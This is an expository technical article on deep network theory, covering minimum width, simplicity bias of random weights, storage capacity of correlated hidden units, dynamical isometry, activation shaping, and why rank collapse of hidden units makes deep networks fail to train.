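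A smooth hill over a plane violates this condition because its points of equal height form closed loops. No ReLU network with at most two units per layer can approximate the hill, however deep it is, but three units per layer are enough. The condition does not rule out XOR on its four inputs, because any function on separate points can be extended to the whole plane in a way that meets the condition.

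These theorems count units, but they also apply to wide networks that have lost rank. If a layer's activations for all inputs lie in an affine subspace of dimension k, then k of its units determine the rest and can replace the layer. A network with 500 units per layer is therefore equivalent to one of width k if every hidden layer has centred rank k. For k = 1, this replacement is the collapse theorem, and a monotone network with a thresholded output is then a perceptron. For k between 2 and d, the network can still compute XOR but cannot form a hill over all d inputs. These results depend on exact rank, though, and a layer with R very close to 1 can still have exact rank 500.

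*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) extends the minimum to other activation functions, proving that every continuous monotone one requires a width of at least d + 1. With one input, the proof relies, like the perceptron argument, on the fact that a chain of monotone units is monotone and so cannot approximate a function that rises and then falls. According to a survey, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), d + 1 is also the exact minimum for networks with one output and Leaky-ReLU, which gives negative sums a small slope instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does.

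Extra connections lower the required width. Hanin and Sellke point out that if every hidden layer receives the input directly and connects directly to the output, width 1 is enough to approximate any continuous function. The construction turns each unit of a wide single-hidden-layer network into its own layer. Johnson cites a similar result by Raúl Rojas, who showed that a chain of single perceptrons can separate any two finite sets of points if each perceptron also receives the original input. Without these connections, a layered network of width 1 is weak because its second unit receives only the first unit's output, which depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs.

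### What random weights compute

Random weights can tend to produce very different functions in two networks with the same architecture. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied this for Boolean functions, which assign 0 or 1 to each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. They measure a function's simplicity by its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs that receive a 1. The entropy is 1 if 0 and 1 are equally common and 0 if the function is constant.

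A single perceptron already favours simple functions. Consider one that takes n-bit inputs and has no bias, with weights drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, and let T be the number of inputs to which it assigns a 1. Mingard and colleagues proved that T is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. This is because, for almost any fixed weight sizes, the 2ⁿ patterns of signs are equally likely and each gives a different T. For n = 7, the constant function 0 therefore has probability 1/128, compared with about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of 7 bits were equally likely.

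Adding linear layers does not change this distribution of T, as Mingard and colleagues also proved. Flipping the sign of all the first-layer weights attached to one input does not change the joint distribution of the weights, so the overall weights have the required symmetry at every depth. If the weights are normally distributed, the overall weight vector points in a uniformly random direction at every depth, so the network has exactly the same chance as a perceptron of computing any given function. Its hidden units still become more correlated with depth, so correlation alone does not make the output of a random linear network simpler.

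ReLU layers make random functions simpler because they make the activations of different inputs more similar. This happens even at infinite width, where the random weights add no correlation between units. If the activations of two inputs make an angle θ in the last hidden layer, the output unit's weighted sums for those inputs have opposite signs with probability θ/π. For orthogonal inputs, this probability is 50% without hidden layers, 16% after ten infinitely wide ReLU layers and about 3% after 100.

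If T of m inputs receive one answer and the rest receive the other, T(m − T) pairs receive different answers. The average number of such pairs is the sum of θ/π over all pairs. Every ReLU layer reduces every angle θ that is not already zero, so the average of p(1 − p), where p = T/m, falls with each layer. Mingard and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks without biases, an additional ReLU layer also lowers the average entropy for any set of inputs, unless all the inputs have already merged. With biases, this holds if the bias variance is large enough or the network already has enough layers.

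In 2019 they also simulated networks with 7 input bits and 64 units per hidden layer. This architecture has the maximum capacity, since a single hidden layer of that width can compute any of the 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of its inputs, whereas a perceptron can compute at most 2⁴⁹ of them. But as the number of layers grew, the probability that random weights gave each of the two constant functions approached one half.

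Mingard and colleagues regard a moderate bias of this kind as useful. An overparameterised network can fit its training data with an enormous number of functions, most of which generalise poorly. If training finds these functions roughly in proportion to how often random weights produce them, a bias toward simple functions could explain why trained networks generalise. They offer some evidence that training does behave this way. The bias also depends on the activation function and the weight scale. According to earlier work they discuss, tanh networks deep in the chaotic phase have no bias toward simple functions.

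### How many examples correlated units can store

Long before the work on collapse, physicists studied how correlated hidden units limit a network's storage capacity, the largest number of random examples per weight that some choice of weights fits perfectly. Each example has a random input and a random answer of +1 or −1, so there is no pattern to exploit. *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks* (2024) credits the basic method to Gardner and Derrida, who used it to show that a perceptron stores two examples per weight.

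The networks in the older work have K hidden units with sign activations, and each unit receives its own N/K of the N inputs. A fixed rule combines the K signs into an answer, which is the majority sign in a committee machine and the product of the signs in a parity machine. Malzahn, Engel and Kanter (1996), in *Storage capacity of correlated perceptrons*, calculated how many examples such units can store when their outputs must have specified correlations with the right answer and with each other. The table shows three cases for K = 3. The correlations between units for the committee and parity machines come from Engel's *Correlation of internal representations in feed-forward neural networks* (1996).

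| Requirement on three hidden units | Correlation of a unit with the right answer | Correlation between two units | Examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit gives the right answer | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Majority is right (committee machine) | 5/12 | −1/6 | 4.02 |
| Product is right (parity machine) | 0 | 0 | 10.37 |

Fully correlated units give the lowest capacity. Each has N/3 weights and must fit every example alone, so the three together store 2N/3 examples, as many as one would. Malzahn and colleagues describe this limit as the network shrinking to a simple perceptron.

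A committee machine does better than a single perceptron because its units can make different mistakes. At 4.02 examples per weight, each unit in a committee of three has to fit about twelve examples for each of its own weights, six times what it can fit alone. Engel found a rule for how the signs of the hidden units are distributed at capacity. Before learning, all eight combinations of three signs are equally likely. Learning keeps the combinations that already give the right answer and moves the others to the nearest combinations that do. If the right answer is +1, half of the examples start with a wrong majority and end up with exactly two units at +1.

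All three units are right on 1/8 of the examples, and exactly one is wrong on the other 7/8. Each unit is therefore wrong on 7/24 of the examples, or 29%, yet the majority is always right. If the units made errors independently at the same rate, two or more would be wrong together on about 21% of the examples, and the committee would fail on those. The correlation between units is slightly negative, −1/6, because their errors never coincide.

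The differences grow with the number of units, K. According to results collected by Malzahn and colleagues, the storage capacity per weight grows like √(log K) for the committee machine and like log K for the parity machine. Low correlation does not guarantee this growth, since the 2024 work on two-layer networks reports that the capacity of similar tree-shaped machines with ReLU units stays finite as K goes to infinity.

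The values 4.02 and 10.37 are approximations obtained with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. They assume replica symmetry, which roughly means that the weight settings that fit the examples form a single cluster. Malzahn and colleagues call their results "a mere first orientation" for this reason. In *Correlations between hidden units in multilayer neural networks and replica symmetry breaking*, Malzahn and Engel (1999) later dropped the assumption for K = 3 and found that the storage capacity changed markedly, but the correlations between hidden units changed only slightly. The value for fully correlated units doesn't depend on the assumption, because it follows from the capacity of a single perceptron.

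All of these correlations are properties of the weights that fit the examples, regardless of the network's initial weights. A network whose units begin almost identical loses storage capacity only if training cannot make them different. In 2019 Chang and Lin found that the same architecture learned XOR from an ordinary initialization but failed when initialized with R = 1, so the architecture can represent XOR and the failure lies in training.

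## How initial weights and activation functions set the rate of collapse

Norm-preserving initialisation fixes one property of the input-output Jacobian J, which is that its squared singular values average 1. They can still spread widely around that average, and the spread sets how fast the hidden units become alike. With an average of 1, Chang and Lin's approximation of R becomes

R ≈ (1 + variance of the squared singular values of J) / N.

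If all the singular values equal 1, R stays at 1/N however deep the network is.

### The growth factor κ

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, calculated this variance for very wide networks at the edge of chaos. It equals κL, where

κ = μ₂/μ₁² − 1 − s₁.

This is the bracket in Chang and Lin's formula, so R ≈ (1 + κL)/N. A linear activation function contributes 0 to κ. ReLU contributes 1, because its slope is 1 for half the sums and 0 for the rest, so μ₁ = μ₂ = ½. Gaussian weights add 1, and orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect, add 0. The table gives the resulting values for 500 units per layer.

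| Activation function | Weights | κ | R after 10 layers | R after 100 layers | Effective units after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Orthogonal | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 500 |
| Tanh, small sums (q* = 0.026) | Orthogonal | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 350 |
| Linear | Gaussian | 1 | 0.022 | 0.202 | 5 |
| ReLU | Orthogonal | 1 | 0.022 | 0.202 | 5 |
| ReLU | Gaussian | 2 | 0.042 | 0.402 | 2.5 |

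Pennington and colleagues simulated networks of width 1,000 with up to 128 layers, and the singular values matched their theory. The values of R hold only under the same conditions as Chang and Lin's formula. The network must be much wider than it is deep and, with ReLU, the inputs must be close together.

The overall scale of the weights doesn't affect κ in linear and ReLU networks, because it multiplies all singular values equally. In narrow networks, He initialization preserves the average squared signal, but the typical signal still shrinks with depth. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) calculates the scale that keeps the typical signal constant in leaky ReLU networks. At width 10 the weights need a standard deviation of 0.525 instead of the 0.447 that He initialization gives, and at width 64 they need 0.180 instead of 0.177. This correction leaves R unchanged.

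### Orthogonal weights and dynamical isometry

A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so every singular value of the Jacobian is exactly 1 in a linear network with orthogonal weights. A round cloud of inputs therefore stays round through any number of layers. With Gaussian weights, the average squared singular value is still 1, but the largest is about 273 after 100 layers.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli, introduced the term dynamical isometry for the condition that all singular values are close to 1. It showed that Gaussian weights miss this condition even when they preserve norms. Orthogonal weights meet it in a linear network, and the training time then doesn't depend on depth. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020) showed that gradient descent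 needs a width proportional to the depth to converge efficiently from Gaussian weights, whereas the width it needs from orthogonal weights doesn't grow with depth.

Tanh networks can come close to isometry because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. For a small sum h, the squared slope is about 1 − 2h². If the sums are normal with average square q*, the variance of this quantity is 8q*², so with orthogonal weights

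κ ≈ 8q*².

Chang and Lin set κ to exactly zero for tanh with orthogonal weights, which is correct only in the limit of very small sums. The error barely matters in networks without biases, though. If the weights have variance 1/N, the signal shrinks slowly from layer to layer and tanh becomes more nearly linear. The sum of 8q² over all layers is then about four times the initial q, however many layers there are, so if q starts at 0.1, R never rises much above 1.4/N.

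Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, tested the effect on training in networks with 200 layers of 400 units, using CIFAR-10, 30 random starts and four optimisers. All the networks started at the edge of chaos, so their gradients neither vanished nor exploded on average. Tanh networks with orthogonal weights and small sums learned fastest, several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. These tanh networks had a q* of about 0.026, which gives an initial R of about 0.005, compared with 0.5 for a ReLU network with orthogonal weights.

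Keeping tanh and changing only the weights is a better test of the effect of correlation between units than comparing tanh with ReLU, because ReLU also makes different inputs merge faster. Orthogonal weights had a large advantage over Gaussian ones when the sums fed into tanh were small, and almost none when the sums were large enough for tanh to curve strongly. The theory predicts this, since orthogonal weights help much only if the activation function contributes little to κ. For tanh networks with orthogonal weights and small sums, the best learning rate fell in proportion to 1/L and the training time grew only in proportion to √L.

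More recent work on plain networks also matches the weights to the activation function. *Beyond Gaussian Initializations* (2025) does this for S-shaped functions symmetric around zero, choosing the amount of random noise in the weights to suit a target depth. Its networks trained without normalisation layers and outperformed those using Xavier, He and orthogonal initialisation early in training. One test used a network with 20 layers of 512 units, 1,000 MNIST images and a single pass through the data, so it gives little evidence about final accuracy or much deeper networks.

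### Why ReLU networks lose directions

In a ReLU layer, about half of the units output zero for any given input, and small changes in those units' sums have no effect. Orthogonal weights rotate the signal before it reaches the units, but the layer still discards about half of the directions. Doubling the weight variance restores the signal's average size by enlarging the directions that remain. After many layers, the singular values are as uneven as in a linear network with Gaussian weights, and κ is 1 in both cases.

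Pennington and colleagues compared ReLU with hard tanh, which clips only large sums. If a fraction p of the units is in the linear range, orthogonal weights give κ = (1 − p)/p. Smaller sums push p towards 1, and p = 1 − 1/L keeps κL near 1 at any depth L. In a 100-layer network, one unit in a hundred then clips. ReLU can't be adjusted this way, because its bend is at zero and p is ½ for sums of any size. Their 2018 paper shows that the difference comes from the position of the bend. The shifted function max(0, h + ½) − ½ can reach dynamical isometry, because small sums stay on its straight part. The weights still have to be orthogonal, because any spread in the singular values of the individual weight matrices grows without limit as layers are added, whatever the activation function.

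*Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) restates the negative result for ReLU, and compares He's weights and independent random orthogonal weights with a structured orthogonal scheme. Structure matters because the negative result assumes that the weights are random relative to which units are on. Suppose instead that the units come in pairs, one receiving the sum z and the other −z, and that the next layer gives the two outputs opposite weights. Since

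ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z,

the pair passes z on exactly. A layer of 500 units arranged in this way carries 250 directions through any depth without distortion. The cost is that the network starts out as a linear function of its input, and becomes nonlinear only when training breaks the symmetry of the pairs.

### Shaping the activation function

Orthogonal weights do nothing to stop different inputs from merging in a wide ReLU network, because the merging is caused by the clipping of negative values. Another approach is to modify the activation function. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) starts from a curve called the C map, which gives the cosine between two inputs' activations at the end of a very wide network as a function of the cosine at the start. A linear network leaves every cosine unchanged.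 In a ReLU network with 100 layers, the C map is almost flat and sends even a cosine of 0 to 0.996.

Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, replaces the activation function φ by

γ(φ(αx + β) + δ),

and uses the four constants to impose four conditions. Two of them keep the signal at a constant size and make that size insensitive to small errors. Another makes orthogonal inputs stay orthogonal through the whole network. The last sets the slope of the whole network's C map at a cosine of 1 to a modest value such as 1.5. This slope is the factor χ from the theory of the edge of chaos, multiplied over all the layers. In a plain network of 100 layers, χ is therefore about 1.004 per layer, so nearby inputs move apart very slowly. Because weights and biases can undo the shifts and rescalings, the set of functions that the network can represent stays the same.

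The method doesn't work fully for ReLU, because rescaling the input of a ReLU has the same effect as rescaling its output, which leaves too few free constants. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, use leaky ReLU instead and treat the slope α for negative sums as the free constant. With the signal size preserved, one layer then changes a cosine c to

c + (1 − α)² / (π(1 + α²)) · (√(1 − c²) − c · arccos c).

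Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary ReLU rule, and α = 1 gives a linear network, which leaves the cosine c unchanged. Zhang and colleagues choose α so that the whole network maps a cosine of 0 to 0.9 or 0.95. For a target of 0.9 in a 100-layer network, solving the rule gives α ≈ 0.57. An ordinary ReLU network raises the cosine from 0 to 0.9 in 12 or 13 layers.

The tailored slope also slows the growth of correlation between units. For leaky ReLU with orthogonal weights, κ = ((1 − α²)/(1 + α²))², which is 0.26 at α = 0.57. At width 500 and depth 100, R is about 0.054, which corresponds to 18 effective units, compared with 5 for ReLU. In deeper networks the tailored slope moves closer to 1 and κL levels off at about 28, so R stays near 29/N instead of growing with depth.

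Zhang and colleagues tested these tailored rectifiers in 2022 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They compared plain convolutional networks with ResNets, which have normalisation layers and skip connections that add a block's input to its output. The table shows the percentage of validation images classified correctly after 90 passes through the training data. SGD is ordinary gradient descent on small batches of examples, and K-FAC is an optimiser that corrects each step for the curvature of the loss.

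| Layers | Optimiser | ResNet | Plain network, ReLU | Plain network, tailored rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 76.4 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| 50 | SGD | 76.3 | 63.7 | 71.0 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 77.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| 101 | SGD | 77.9 | 41.6 | 70.0 |

All the networks started from orthogonal weights, so the gap between the two plain networks comes from the activation function. The gap is largest, at 28 percentage points, with 101 layers and SGD. The tailored networks did about equally well from Gaussian weights, which suggests that merging inputs did more harm than correlated units in these networks. Learning the negative slope during training, from a starting value of 0 or 0.25, gave worse results than calculating it in advance. Going from 50 to 101 layers did not improve the plain networks, but it improved the ResNets by about 1.5 points. After 180 passes with K-FAC, the gap to the ResNet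 narrowed to 0.6 points at 50 layers and 1.7 at 101.

### The covariance equation

The calculations for shaped activation functions assume that the network is much wider than it is deep. *The Neural Covariance SDE* describes networks whose width and depth grow together. It considers Gaussian weights and an activation function with slope 1 + a₊/√N for positive sums and 1 + a₋/√N for negative ones, so the function approaches a straight line as the network widens. With t = ℓ/N, the cosine c between two inputs then follows a stochastic differential equation, an equation for a quantity that drifts and also receives random kicks:

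dc = [ν(c) − ½c(1 − c²)] dt + (1 − c²) dB,

ν(c) = (a₊ − a₋)²/(2π) · (√(1 − c²) − c · arccos c).

dB is the random increment. The term ν comes from the bend in the activation function and pushes the inputs' representations together. It has the same form as the change that one tailored rectifier layer makes. The other two terms come from the Gaussian weights and are the same for a linear network, so shaping the activation function can't remove them. This is also why κ falls only to 1 when the weights are Gaussian.

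The slopes must approach 1 at the rate 1/√N. If they approach it more slowly, all inputs merge in the limit, and if they approach it faster, the network becomes linear. In simulations of 8,192 networks with 150 layers of 150 units and slopes of 1 and about 0.92, the distribution of the final cosine closely matched the equation. For smooth activation functions, the corresponding change is to replace φ(x) by sφ(x/s), with s proportional to √N. The signal can then become infinite at a finite depth if ¾φ″(0)² + φ‴(0) is positive. For tanh this quantity is −2, so the signal stays finite.

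### Normalised activation functions that separate inputs

*A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale, 2020) proves that depth makes different inputs less alike and that this helps training, which seems to contradict the account of merging inputs. The paper changes the activation function only by shifting and scaling it so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1 when its input is a standard normal variable. This removes the constant offset that ReLU adds to every input's activations.

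In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the cosine between the representations of any two inputs that are not equal or opposite falls towards zero exponentially with depth. The rate depends on a coefficient of nonlinearity, 1 − (E[Xσ(X)])², where σ is the normalised activation function and X is standard normal. The coefficient is 0 for a linear function and about 0.27 for normalised ReLU. For inputs with an initial cosine of 0.99, the cosine is at most ½ after 32 normalised ReLU layers, and this upper bound then halves about every five layers. The matrix of inner products between the representations approaches the identity matrix, which is the easiest case for gradient descent. In sufficiently wide networks trained with small steps, the training error then falls at a rate that doesn't depend on how similar the inputs were initially.

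The two results agree once we account for the offset. Martens and colleagues show that χ is at least 1 for any activation function that keeps orthogonal inputs orthogonal, and equals 1 only if the function is linear. Normalised ReLU therefore puts the network in the chaotic phase, with χ ≈ 1.47. Deep Kernel Shaping also keeps orthogonal inputs orthogonal, but limits the product of χ over all layers to about 1.5. With normalised ReLU, the product over 32 layers is about 200,000, and squared gradients grow by the same factor as they propagate back to the first layer.

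In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues trained networks with 32 layers of 3,000 normalised ReLU units on CIFAR-10 and found that these units were a workable replacement for normalisation layers. Das and colleagues had shown that deep random networks that separate their inputs are hard to learn from examples, and Agarwal and colleagues extended this result to many more activation functions.

Normalising the activation function doesn't lower κ. Subtracting a constant leaves the slopes unchanged, and rescaling multiplies all of them equally, so normalised ReLU still has κ = 1 with orthogonal weights and κ = 2 with Gaussian weights. Over a small neighbourhood of inputs, its units become correlated as fast as ordinary ReLU units. For widely separated inputs, the nonlinear part of the activation function adds new directions that the formula for R doesn't include.

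### What nearly linear layers cost

Methods that hold R and the input cosines steady in very deep networks work by making each layer almost linear. For tanh with orthogonal weights, κL = 1 at 10,000 layers requires a typical weighted sum of about 0.06. At that size, tanh differs from a straight line by about 0.1%, so each layer does little more than rotate the signal.

Martens and colleagues give an extreme example of a network that avoids collapse but remains effectively linear. Its activation function is a shifted ReLU, max(0, u + a) − a with a = 10¹⁰⁰, which equals u for every input that could occur in practice. The network keeps all its directions and trains easily as a linear network. It has the same capacity as an ordinary ReLU network, because its biases could shift the bend back to zero. However, gradient descent would have to change the parameters by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰ to get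 there, so in practice the network can learn only linear functions. For this reason, Deep Kernel Shaping requires the slope of the C map at 1 to be clearly above 1.

Experiments by Pennington and colleagues in 2017 support a compromise. They varied q* in tanh networks with orthogonal weights and found that a small nonzero q*, rather than the smallest value, gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy, and kept the singular values most even later in training. They measured evenness as the squared mean of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ divided by their mean square, which is 1/(N·R) in Chang and Lin's approximation. By this measure, the networks that began with slightly fewer effective units had more of them later in training.

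Small changes at each layer can still add up to a useful function. Measured by its C map, a 100-layer network of tailored rectifiers is initially about as nonlinear as a ReLU network with 12 or 13 layers. Whether the depth helps depends on what training does with the additional layers. On ImageNet, the plain networks did no better with 101 layers than with 50.

### What extra width costs

Widening the layers lowers R without making them linear. With κ = 1 and 100 layers, increasing the width from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number of effective units from about 10 to about 99. It also raises the number of weights from 100 million to 10 billion, because each layer has N² weights.

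Extra width can also make a network less able to adapt to its data. With the usual scaling, the similarities that an infinitely wide network assigns to pairs of inputs are fixed before it sees any data. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, separated this effect from the benefits of having more units by studying deep Gaussian processes. Each layer of such a model can already represent any continuous function at width 1, so widening it adds no capacity. They proved that as the layers widen, the model converges to an ordinary single-layer Gaussian process. A narrow model fitted to data averages over many sets of features, giving more weight to those that suit the data, while the infinitely wide model has only one set.

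In 2021 they also measured the best width for several kinds of model. On six small regression datasets, deep Gaussian processes usually did best at width 1 or 2, and Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of the weights, usually did best at 8 to 16 units. Ordinary networks trained with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, were most accurate at roughly 1,000 units on MNIST and between 500 and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and less accurate at greater widths.

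These peaks don't always limit useful width. With almost no L2 penalty, wider networks tended to do better on MNIST. The theory also assumes Gaussian distributions over the weights, and Pleiss and Cunningham note that other ways of scaling a network to infinite width avoid the fixed similarities. Their analysis doesn't cover how width helps optimisation, which matters for deep plain networks. Where the peak applies, a 100-layer network with 1,000 Gaussian ReLU units per layer is at the best width but starts with only about five effective units per layer. Making it wide enough to keep a hundred effective units would put it far past the peak.

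## Why training fails from a collapsed start

A collapsed network can often still represent the function it is supposed to learn, so if it fails to learn that function, the cause must be in the weight updates.

For one training example, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is δⱼxᵢ, where xᵢ is the activation that the weight multiplies and δⱼ, the error signal, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum of the unit that the weight feeds. The gradient for a whole weight matrix is therefore a matrix of these products, which has rank one. A batch gradient averages these matrices over the examples, and if the examples are varied, the average can have a high rank.

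### Gradients that lie on one line

Suppose the activations in the last hidden layer all lie on one line through the origin, so that example p produces cₚu, where u is the same for every example. The gradient for the weights into output unit k is then δₖcₚu, which lies along u for every example. Daneshmand and colleagues proved this in 2020 and named the effect directional gradient vanishing. Pictures of a shoe and a shirt change these weights along the same line, and only the sign and size of the change can differ. The update can be as large as in a network without this collapse and still contain almost no information about the image.

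In a wide ReLU network, where different inputs end up with nearly the same representation, cₚ is also nearly the same for all examples. The gradient then depends on the label but hardly on the input, so the last layer can learn how common each class is and little else. With ten equally common classes, the network's accuracy is then 10%.

The same argument applies to every weight matrix above a collapsed layer. Its update has rank one even when averaged over a batch of any size, so in a 500 × 500 matrix only 500 numbers, the averages of cₚδⱼ, determine how all 250,000 weights change. Error signals travel back through the transposes of the same random matrices, so in the early layers of a very deep network they also lie close to one line. The first layer's weights are an exception on the input side, because they multiply the raw inputs, which still differ from one another. Gradient descent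 can therefore still change which weighted sum of the inputs a collapsed network passes on, which is also what a perceptron learns.

Daneshmand and colleagues looked for this effect in VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, using CIFAR-10. Without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sums over a small batch of examples, the gradients of different images were perfectly aligned and the network didn't train. Replacing the images with random pixels hardly changed the course of training, and a learning rate 100 times larger didn't help.

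These results show that the updates had become independent of the images, but depth may not be the only reason. The PyTorch starting weights had a variance of 1/(3N), so each ReLU layer multiplies the average squared signal by ½ · N · 1/(3N) = 1/6. Backpropagation shrinks the squared gradients by the same factor per layer. Pooling layers aside, 18 layers shrink the squared gradients by a factor of about 10¹⁴ and the gradients themselves by about 10⁷, which a hundredfold larger learning rate cannot make up for. Weights this small also put the network deep in the ordered phase, so the representations of different inputs merge within a few layers.

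### Units that receive the same updates

Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights produce the same output and receive the same error signal, so gradient descent gives them identical updates and they remain identical. If only their incoming weights are equal, their outgoing weights still receive equal updates, because each update is an error signal times the output that the two units share. The loss then depends only on the sum of the two outgoing weights, so it is flat along one direction in weight space. Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, called these points overlap singularities and argued that they slow learning in deep networks.

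Random weights practically never produce units that are exact copies of one another. In a nearly collapsed layer, the units differ slightly from multiples of one another, and these differences lie along directions with little variance. The less variance these directions have, the more slowly the next layer learns from the differences.

Suppose a linear output unit with a squared-error loss receives input along two uncorrelated directions with variances λ₁ > λ₂. Gradient descent diverges if the learning rate ε exceeds 2/λ₁. Each step multiplies the error along the weak direction by 1 − ελ₂, so without divergence this factor can't be smaller than 1 − 2λ₂/λ₁. If R is 0.99, the strong direction holds 99.5% of the variance and λ₁/λ₂ is 199, so the error along the weak direction needs at least about 100 steps to fall by a factor of e. At R = 0.995 it needs at least about 200.

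Delays of this size are tolerable. But in a 100-layer linear network with Gaussian weights, the median direction has a variance of about 10⁻³⁰, so no training run is long enough for the last layer to learn from it. The earlier layers would first have to enlarge the weak directions, but their updates are also nearly collinear.

### Learning AND but not XOR

In 2019 Chang and Lin deliberately induced collapse to see which tasks a network could still learn. Their network had 50 layers of 500 units and low-rank initial weights with a bottleneck of 30. For comparison, in a linear network only 30 units wide, the ratio of averages puts R at about 0.98 after 50 layers. The gradients in the experiment were normal in size. The network learned AND as a two-class problem but failed on XOR, a four-class version of AND, and MNIST.

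The results for two-class AND and XOR fit a network that trains like a perceptron. One weighted sum is enough for AND, and the first layer can still learn which sum to use. A reviewer of *Batch normalization provably avoids ranks collapse for randomly initialised deep networks* (Daneshmand et al., NeurIPS 2020) similarly noted that a collapsed network can still solve a two-class problem if the classes differ along the surviving direction.

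The failures on four-class AND and MNIST don't follow from the limits of a perceptron in the same way. If z is the one number that survives, the output layer gives class k a score of aₖz + bₖ and picks the class with the highest score. Each score is a straight line in z, so with four classes the highest-scoring class can change up to three times as z increases. One number can therefore separate four classes, or ten by the same reasoning, if each class has its own stretch of z. Gradient descent has trouble finding such a z because the layers below must arrange all the classes in order along one line while every update has rank one. These two failures are better evidence of a training problem than of a lack of capacity.

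Accuracy on XOR is a poor test of whether a network has become a perceptron. A perceptron can get at most 75%, but gradient descent on a smooth loss doesn't lead to that solution. With the logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, the best weights for a single unit on XOR are all zero. The unit then gives each input a probability of ½, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Close to this point, small remaining weights determine the four answers, so the accuracy can be 25%, 50% or 75%. A failed run at 50% is therefore as consistent with a perceptron as one at 75%. A loss stuck at 0.693 is also consistent with a perceptron, but it is consistent with a network whose output doesn't depend on its input as well.

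### Training runs on MNIST

In the same work, Chang and Lin trained networks from ordinary random weights to see how often training fails. The networks had 25 to 500 layers of 500 units each, used tanh or ReLU, and started from Gaussian or orthogonal weights scaled to preserve norms. The optimisers were SGD, SGD with momentum (which adds a running average of past steps), Adam and RMSProp. The last two rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient.

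The experiment covered 16 combinations of activation function, weights and optimiser. Each combination was tested with 99 pairs of depth and learning rate, and each pair was run 20 times. That makes 1,980 runs per combination and 31,680 in all. A run counted as successful if its training accuracy exceeded 90% within 100 passes through the data.

Of these runs, 13,101 (41%) failed. After training, R averaged 0.995 in the failed networks, or about one effective unit, and 0.32 in the successful ones, or about three. Under plain SGD, the number of failures rose with κ, the factor that sets how fast R grows with depth in random networks.

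| κ | Activation function and initial weights | Failed runs out of 1,980 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0 | Tanh, orthogonal | 62 | 3% |
| about 1 | Tanh, Gaussian, and ReLU, orthogonal | 712 for one, 882 for the other | 36% and 45% |
| 2 | ReLU, Gaussian | 1,775 | 90% |

With the other three optimisers, the failure counts no longer followed the order of κ. Whether training fails therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the initial spread of the singular values.

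Failures were also most common when both the depth and the learning rate were large, and shallow networks could be trained at much higher rates. Compared with SGD, momentum lowered the highest workable rate by a factor of about 3, and Adam and RMSProp lowered it by a factor of about 100. Chang and Lin recommend small learning rates for deep networks, to keep R from rising to 1.

### Is high correlation a cause or a symptom?

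Chang and Lin conclude that the loss of effective units is the main reason for the failures. The averages of 0.995 and 0.32 cannot establish this because they describe networks after training, and the units might have become nearly identical as a result of the failed training.

Most of the failed networks did not start with R near 1. Chang and Lin measured how deep a random network of width 500 must be to have only one effective unit in at least half of 20 draws. With ReLU, the depth is 262 layers for Gaussian weights and 325 for orthogonal ones. With tanh, it is 4,243 layers for Gaussian weights and more than 10,000 for orthogonal ones.

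No training run used more than 500 layers, so random weights alone could not have collapsed the tanh networks to one unit. Random Gaussian weights could have collapsed ReLU networks deeper than 262 layers, but those depths make up only about a fifth of the tested range on its logarithmic scale, and 90% of the runs failed under SGD. Most of the collapse in the failed networks therefore happened during training.

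In a network with 100 layers of 500 tanh units and Gaussian weights, R starts at about 0.2. When Chang and Lin trained such networks on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01, R rose sharply in more than 70% of the hidden layers within 10 updates, or 1,000 images. The rise began at the output layer and spread back towards the input. In runs without this jump, R in the output layer rose at first and then fell, but stayed above its initial value.

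The collapse happens even when a network has nothing to learn, so failure to learn can't be the cause in that case. Chang and Lin repeated the experiment with random inputs and replaced the derivatives of the loss at the output with random numbers. Within 10 updates at the same learning rate, the units in every hidden layer became much more correlated.

The form of the updates suggests why training fails. With R at 0.2, the activations in a deep layer fill only about five directions, so each update changes the weights mainly along those directions. A small step has little effect on a random weight matrix whose 500 directions have comparable strength, but a large step makes a few directions much stronger than the rest. The next layer's activations then become more collinear, and the next update is concentrated in even fewer directions.

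On this account, steps that are too large for the network drive the correlation R towards 1, and the resulting collinear gradients then keep the network from recovering. Correlation at the start makes this more likely because it confines the early updates to a few directions.

The experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation for the effect of κ. A network with a large κ stretches some directions much more than others, and greater stretching generally makes the loss steeper. Gradient descent becomes unstable when a step is too large for the steepest direction of the loss, so networks with a large κ could fail at high learning rates even if correlated units did no harm. Pennington and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell in proportion to 1/L even for tanh networks with orthogonal weights, whose units start almost uncorrelated.

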